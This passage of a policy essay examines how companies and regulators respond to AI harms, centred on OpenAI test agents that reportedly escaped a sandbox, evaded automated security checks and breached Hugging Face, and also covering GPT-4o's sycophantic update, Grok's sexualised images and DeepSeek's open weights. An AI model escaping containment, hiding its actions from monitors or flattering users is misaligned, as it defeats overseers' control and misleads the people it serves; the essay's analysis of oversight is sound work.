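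The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises interviews by Reuters and TIME. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once, that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, and that nobody monitored the test system by default. An employee told TIME that models had escaped sandboxes before and that it was "impossible to patch every single thing" a creative AI could do.

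An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained inaccuracies but gave no examples. Interviewees described a fast pace and a heavy workload, which could make staff reluctant to interrupt a test. The interviews don't show that anyone let this test continue in order to meet a release date.

### What stopping would have cost

Stopping one ExploitGym run would have delayed some results. OpenAI uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so even a justified pause could have had a small downside for safety.

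Stopping later was much more disruptive and expensive. By mid-August OpenAI had paused two weeks of training on models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run of that type was on hold, and many research projects were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. Some of this was a response to the hacking abilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra, not just to the breach. Mowshowitz's *What Happened* put the computing cost of the first investigation alone at about $7 million.

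Suppose a week's pause in June would have cost $500,000 and prevented the breach. If OpenAI counted only the $7 million investigation, the pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of a breach was above about 7%. The threshold would be lower if OpenAI also counted the delays to its research and the harm to Hugging Face. But staff deciding whether to interrupt a test may not think much about a company they don't know is at risk.

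But responders see many alerts. If only one in 50 led to a breach, pausing for a week after every alert would cost $25 million for each $7 million investigation avoided. A pause of a few hours would be cheaper, and might be long enough for someone who understands the models to look at the evidence.

### OpenAI's verdict and its new rules

OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault.

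OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. Staff receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the training or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also building a system to end a test if nobody responds.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Drug approval also requires a reason to proceed.

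But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI decides which ones those are. The staff who investigated in June knew the alert was real but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, someone could make a similar mistake when setting the severity levels. No outsider can order a pause if OpenAI's staff decide against one.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents did. The alert would also have given staff much less time than the two weeks they had after the June alert. Better monitoring will help only if the people who receive the warnings act on them.

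### California's reporting threshold

California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

The law's provision about models that deceive their developers might support the opposite argument. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But California would have had to show that the evasion materially increased catastrophic risk, which is much harder than showing that the agents hid what they were doing.

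Even if a law had covered the incident, a report might not have come in time. The table shows when reports would have been due if California's 15-day deadline or New York's 72-hour deadline had applied.

| What counts as discovery | California's deadline | New York's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Alert traced to the test, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
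| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

If the June alert counted as discovery, California would have received the report on the second day of the breach. If discovery came only with the link to Hugging Face, both deadlines would have fallen after OpenAI's public announcement. A short deadline therefore helps only if a company must report early signs of lost control, before anyone outside it is harmed.

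Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047. But the injunctions that bill would have allowed could have helped only if someone had told the attorney general about the models before 11 July.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal defines those incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

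This would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that attacked only its developer's systems, which is mostly what the June alert seemed to show. OpenAI may have wanted a narrow definition to avoid reporting every minor escape, and a regulator with few staff might want the same. A separate duty to report a model's unauthorised internet access would give officials more warning.

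SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached "critical", the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. Whether OpenAI followed its framework is a separate legal question from whether it should have reported the breach.

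Other states have used their general investigative powers. The Next Web reported that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. As in the DuPont lawsuits, internal messages may show more about the early warnings than the company's published account.

### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts the research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and politicians disagree about how this applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained.

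OpenAI has a reasonable case that the exemption applies. An internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. According to The Next Web, the AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply once the model is on the market. OpenAI could also argue that "real-world testing" means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that it had tried to keep the models inside. Developers need to look for dangerous abilities before release, and some might test less if every experiment triggered the Act's full duties.

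The first argument against the exemption is that the harm happened outside the sandbox. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. If the exemption still applied after an accidental escape, a developer whose sandbox failed would face fewer duties than one that openly ran a trial on real systems, which would oddly reward weak containment.

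The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption covers escaped models.

The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI has released that model, and the model's agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. But this was a smaller part of the intrusion, and the Commission would have to establish whether the model was already on the EU market at the time. OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, though the duties had applied since August 2025.

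Even if the Act applies, the Commission would need to choose a suitable measure. It could ask the developer to improve risk assessment, monitoring or security, and back that request with the fines in the Act. This would make more sense than withdrawing a model from sale, which does nothing if the developer isn't selling it.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's inquiries also cover Anthropic. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. It seems to have found the evidence only when it later reviewed its records, so it probably failed to detect the access at the time. People at OpenAI, by contrast, had noticed the warnings but failed to act on them.

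By 7 September the Commission was in contact with both companies and working with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Another incident involving OpenAI's models, affecting a German website, had just come to light. This gave the Commission a more direct European interest than the attack on Hugging Face alone.

The German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) said on 9 October that the Commission had asked both companies for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the dispute over the Act's reach. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

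In November the Commission was seeking more detail, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

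These questions are sensible, but the most useful question may be who let the June test continue and why, because the answer would show whether OpenAI's new rules address the cause. The public descriptions of the requests don't include that question, though the one about changed practices could partly answer it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

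A case as long as the one against X would last until about the end of 2028, but the breach lasted about two days. An investigation can make another breach less likely, but an outside regulator that starts with written questions has no realistic chance of stopping a breach in progress.

### How far the Madoff comparison goes

The closest earlier case is probably the SEC's handling of Bernard Madoff, in which staff had the evidence, dealt with a related problem and didn't share what they knew. In both cases, people without the right expertise saw a warning and mistook it for something more ordinary.

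But the SEC had to get its evidence from Madoff, who was lying, or from third parties. OpenAI owned the computers, the records and the models, so it could have stopped the test without proving anything to anyone. Delay also did OpenAI great harm in the end, whereas Madoff profited from every extra year.

OpenAI's staff were also in a more awkward position than SEC examiners, because they worked for the company whose test they might have interrupted. In that respect, the case is more like DuPont's, and both companies had evidence of a danger that outsiders couldn't see. But DuPont kept its evidence from the public for decades, while OpenAI disclosed its role the day after making the connection, and its leaders seem not to have understood the earlier warnings.

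OpenAI's quick disclosure is only weak evidence that a developer would report an incident nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, brought in the FBI and found traces of OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI would have taken a risk by staying silent. Anthropic's disclosure is somewhat better evidence, because it came from its own search. But Anthropic searched after OpenAI's announcement, when regulators and journalists were already asking whether similar incidents had happened at other developers.

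## Stopping harm from AI systems already in use

OpenAI could have ended the test behind the Hugging Face breach at any time. A company can act almost as quickly once the public is using a model, as long as the model runs on the company's computers and people reach it over the internet, because everyone gets a new version as soon as the company installs it. DuPont could not stop the harm from PFOA this quickly, because the chemical stays in groundwater long after a factory stops using it.

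A company that hosts an AI system can stop harm by changing the model for all users, restricting a feature, closing the account of someone who misuses the system, or withdrawing the product. But closing an account doesn't fix a fault that affects everyone, and changing the model doesn't delete images it has already produced.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

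OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, including about two between detection on Sunday and the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

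The gap is longer if it is measured from when people first noticed a problem. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the numbers look good.

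The update was popular in testing, which shows the risk of relying on companies to correct themselves. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A company that looked only at such ratings might have kept the update.

OpenAI also had an easy way back. It still had the previous version, and nobody had come to rely on the new one.

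### Grok's images of real people

xAI offers its chatbot Grok through a website, an app and the social network X. In late December 2025, X users gained a tool for editing other people's pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

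*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records most of the early official steps in the table below. The dates of the companies' restrictions come from a Dutch court judgment discussed below (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026).

| Date | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| About 29 December 2025 | X | Announced the editing tool |
| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors | Said they would investigate |
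| 3 January | Reuters | Reported a "flood" of nearly nude images of real people |
| 3 January | India's government | Sent X a formal notice |
| 4 January | xAI | Strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children, by its own account |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Demanded an explanation |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
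| About 9 January | X and xAI | Limited image generation to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X | Announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Expanded an investigation of X to include xAI |
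| 20 January | xAI | Had restrictions on images of real people in place worldwide, by its own account |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened a privacy investigation |
| 26 March | Amsterdam District Court | Banned the images, with daily penalties |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that X and xAI had broken the law |
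| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies |
| 2 December | EU | Began applying its ban on AI systems that make such images |

X could have switched the tool off. Its users had managed without it until late December, so their reliance on it doesn't explain the delay. On the campaign group's figures, Grok was producing an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, removing the tool on 4 January, the day after Reuters' report, instead of limiting it to paying users on 9 January, would have prevented roughly 1.4 million images.

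The Guardian reported on 16 January that, despite the restrictions, it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post the videos on X.

*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports an allegation by Virginia's attorney general that the companies removed standard protections to attract users to a chatbot that was behind its competitors. The companies' AI division replied that such content has no place in Grok and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If Virginia is right, the companies accepted the risk in order to attract users, much as DuPont accepted pollution in order to make Teflon.

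### A Dutch foundation gets an order first

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). It had written to the companies on 4 February and received no reply for a month. It asked for an urgent hearing on 19 February, and the judge ruled 35 days later.

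On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person. The companies said it refused when they tried the same prompts.

Justified doubt about whether the safeguards worked was enough for the judge, so Offlimits didn't have to prove how often they failed. The companies had added to that doubt by arguing both that Grok couldn't produce child abuse images and that no company could guarantee full compliance. They also hadn't tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because doing so is illegal.

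A few refusals are weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a filter fails once in every 1,000 requests. Someone who tries 100 prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but if people made 270,000 requests a day, the filter would let through about 270 images daily. The last step in enforcement, checking that the conduct has ended, is therefore harder for an AI model than for a chimney's emissions.

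The companies also argued that users were responsible for the images. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is also liable. Each of the three companies faced a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeyed the order, up to €10 million, so the penalty would stop growing after 100 days of disobedience.

### Where the regulators' cases stood in December

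The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded in June that the companies had launched Grok's image tool without proper safeguards. He recommended that they suspend the tool until those were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. But he can't order changes or impose fines, according to Reuters' *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes* (2026). xAI agreed to some of his recommendations, but he found that X was still breaking the law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

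Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it, including on an interim basis. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in early December, with no provisional finding.

In one case, Ofcom noticed that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, and X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The problem had little to do with Grok, but the fix suggests that X could respond quickly to a specific complaint from a regulator with real powers.

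The European Commission's investigation was also undecided after more than ten months. If it takes as long as the Commission's first case against X, the decision will come in January 2028. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X has to report every year on the risks its platform creates, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images as "low risk". The Commission therefore has to decide both whether X can leave a built-in chatbot out of these reports and whether the safeguards were adequate.

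The Commission and Ofcom also face pressure from the US government, which has objected to European rules for online platforms. After Ofcom opened its investigation, the State Department said "nothing is off the table" in its response, according to Lawfare. There is no public evidence that the pressure has slowed Ofcom.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it hadn't enforced its existing rules. The criticism is fair in X's case. But the duty to assess these risks applies only to very large platforms, and many "nudification" services, which alter photographs to make people appear naked, are small websites. The ban covers these sites too, and victims can enforce it directly in court.

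It is too early to judge the EU's ban on AI nudification tools. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that Europeans could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. Shortly before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it (*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

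On the day the ban began, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which help people find these services, what they were doing to keep the apps away from users, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### The account OpenAI closed before a shooting

Sometimes the danger comes from a user, and changing the model wouldn't remove it. In June 2025 about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police about violent scenarios involving guns that a Canadian teenager had written in ChatGPT. Managers decided against it but closed the account for breaking OpenAI's rules. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people, five of them students, and wounded 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

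This account comes from Barrientos's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?*, a summary of press reports on the website Gadget Review, so the details of the internal debate are less certain than those in the Grok case. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Canada's AI minister called OpenAI's earlier silence "very disturbing" and summoned its safety staff to Ottawa.

OpenAI's managers thought the chats didn't show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm", the company's threshold for telling the police. They also cited privacy. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and some who write about violence are writing fiction or trying to cope with disturbing thoughts. Those trying to cope might stop looking for help if they expected a visit from the police.

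False alarms would also be common. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users wrote something that worried a reviewer, that would be 5,000 people. If ten of them were planning an attack, reporting all 5,000 would send the police to 4,990 people who weren't.

But OpenAI could have reported this user without reporting everyone, because its staff had already picked them out and read the chats. The police also knew things OpenAI may not have, including that officers had previously seized guns from this person over mental health concerns. A report might therefore have meant more to the police than to OpenAI's managers.

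The word "imminent" makes the threshold especially hard to meet. It covers a threat to attack someone tonight, but it could exclude a person who is months away from acting, when the police have the most time to intervene. A more useful rule might let trained reviewers report a serious and credible threat even if its date is unknown, but require more than violent writing.

Nobody can say whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting. Closing the account stopped the person from using ChatGPT through it, but OpenAI could also no longer see what they wrote there. A company that closes an account because it fears violence should therefore decide at the same time whether someone else needs to know.

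### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched a chatbot app in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights of the model behind it. Italy blocked the app within 72 hours, but the weights stayed available on sites such as Hugging Face, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

Italy's block on DeepSeek was of some use even though people could still run the model on their own computers. Italy's data protection authority was worried about what DeepSeek did with users' personal data, and people who run the model themselves don't have to send DeepSeek anything. The block would have achieved much less if the authority had been worried about what the model could help people do.

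A downloaded model is a set of files that can run without any connection to the developer. The developer can remove its official copy and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the correction and may not know who has the old version. People can also share copies through file-sharing networks, rename them or train them further to remove their safeguards. The developer therefore couldn't comply with an order to delete every copy.

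The EU requires developers from outside the bloc to appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact, but the representative can't delete the copies either.

Officials can still order other companies to act:

- Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files and look for renamed copies. CEPS wants the EU to give these sites legal duties because so many downloads pass through them.
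- Cloud services can stop running a model for their customers, if they can tell which model a customer is running.
- Businesses and public bodies that use the model can switch to another one. They often have offices and customers within a regulator's reach, even if the developer, like Clearview, has neither.
- Payment companies, advertisers and app stores can stop supporting services built on the model. ITIF's *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026) recommends this approach for nudification services because nobody can uninvent the technology.

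These orders work best against ordinary commercial use. Suppose 10,000 people and organisations have a copy of a model, and the orders stop 99% of them from using it. If the model screens job applicants unfairly and each user does the same amount of harm, the harm falls by 99%. But if the worry is that the model could help someone build a weapon, the 100 who ignore the orders probably pose the most risk.

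Orders to hosting sites also have drawbacks. A site facing large fines might delete harmless models to be safe, and researchers use open-weight models to study faults that developers would rather not discuss. Users' own copies make a bad release permanent, but they also protect users from a mistaken shutdown. A hospital with its own copy can keep working if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government cuts off access. CEPS notes that Europeans had no say when the US had Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026.

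Withdrawing a hosted model may only delay access to its dangerous abilities, because open models may later match them. In June 2026 CEPS estimated that comparable open models lagged the best closed ones by about six months. An enforcement case as long as the first one against X would last about four times that long.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a single order can no longer cover every copy. A developer could therefore offer a new model only as a hosted service for its first few months, while a rollback like OpenAI's is still possible, and publish the weights if no serious fault appears. Some faults would take longer to emerge, and researchers would have to wait for access. But the delay would do little harm if the model turned out to be safe, and it could prevent the release of a dangerous model, which nobody could undo.

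### How each cause of the gap changes

| Cause | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Harm continues until the developer acts, but one change can reach every user | People make more copies every day, and a later order can't recall them |
| Penalty as a price | A daily penalty can exceed what the developer earns from the model | A fine may deter the next release but can't undo this one |
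| Regulatory capture | Evaluators may depend on the developer for access | Evaluators can test the model without the developer's permission |
| Jurisdiction shopping | A country can block the service, as Indonesia blocked Grok | Users can download the model from a site in another country |
| Reluctance to stop a product | Withdrawal can disrupt every customer at once | Existing users can keep their copies, so an order disrupts less but also achieves less |

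The only clear advantage of downloadable models is a lower risk of regulatory capture, because anyone with enough computing power can test them. The American security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, found that DeepSeek's R1 model was highly susceptible to jailbreaks.

But testing a model doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. OpenAI's staff could read the violent chats because the chats took place on OpenAI's computers. If the same person had run a downloaded model on their own computer, there would have been no account to close and probably nobody to raise the alarm.
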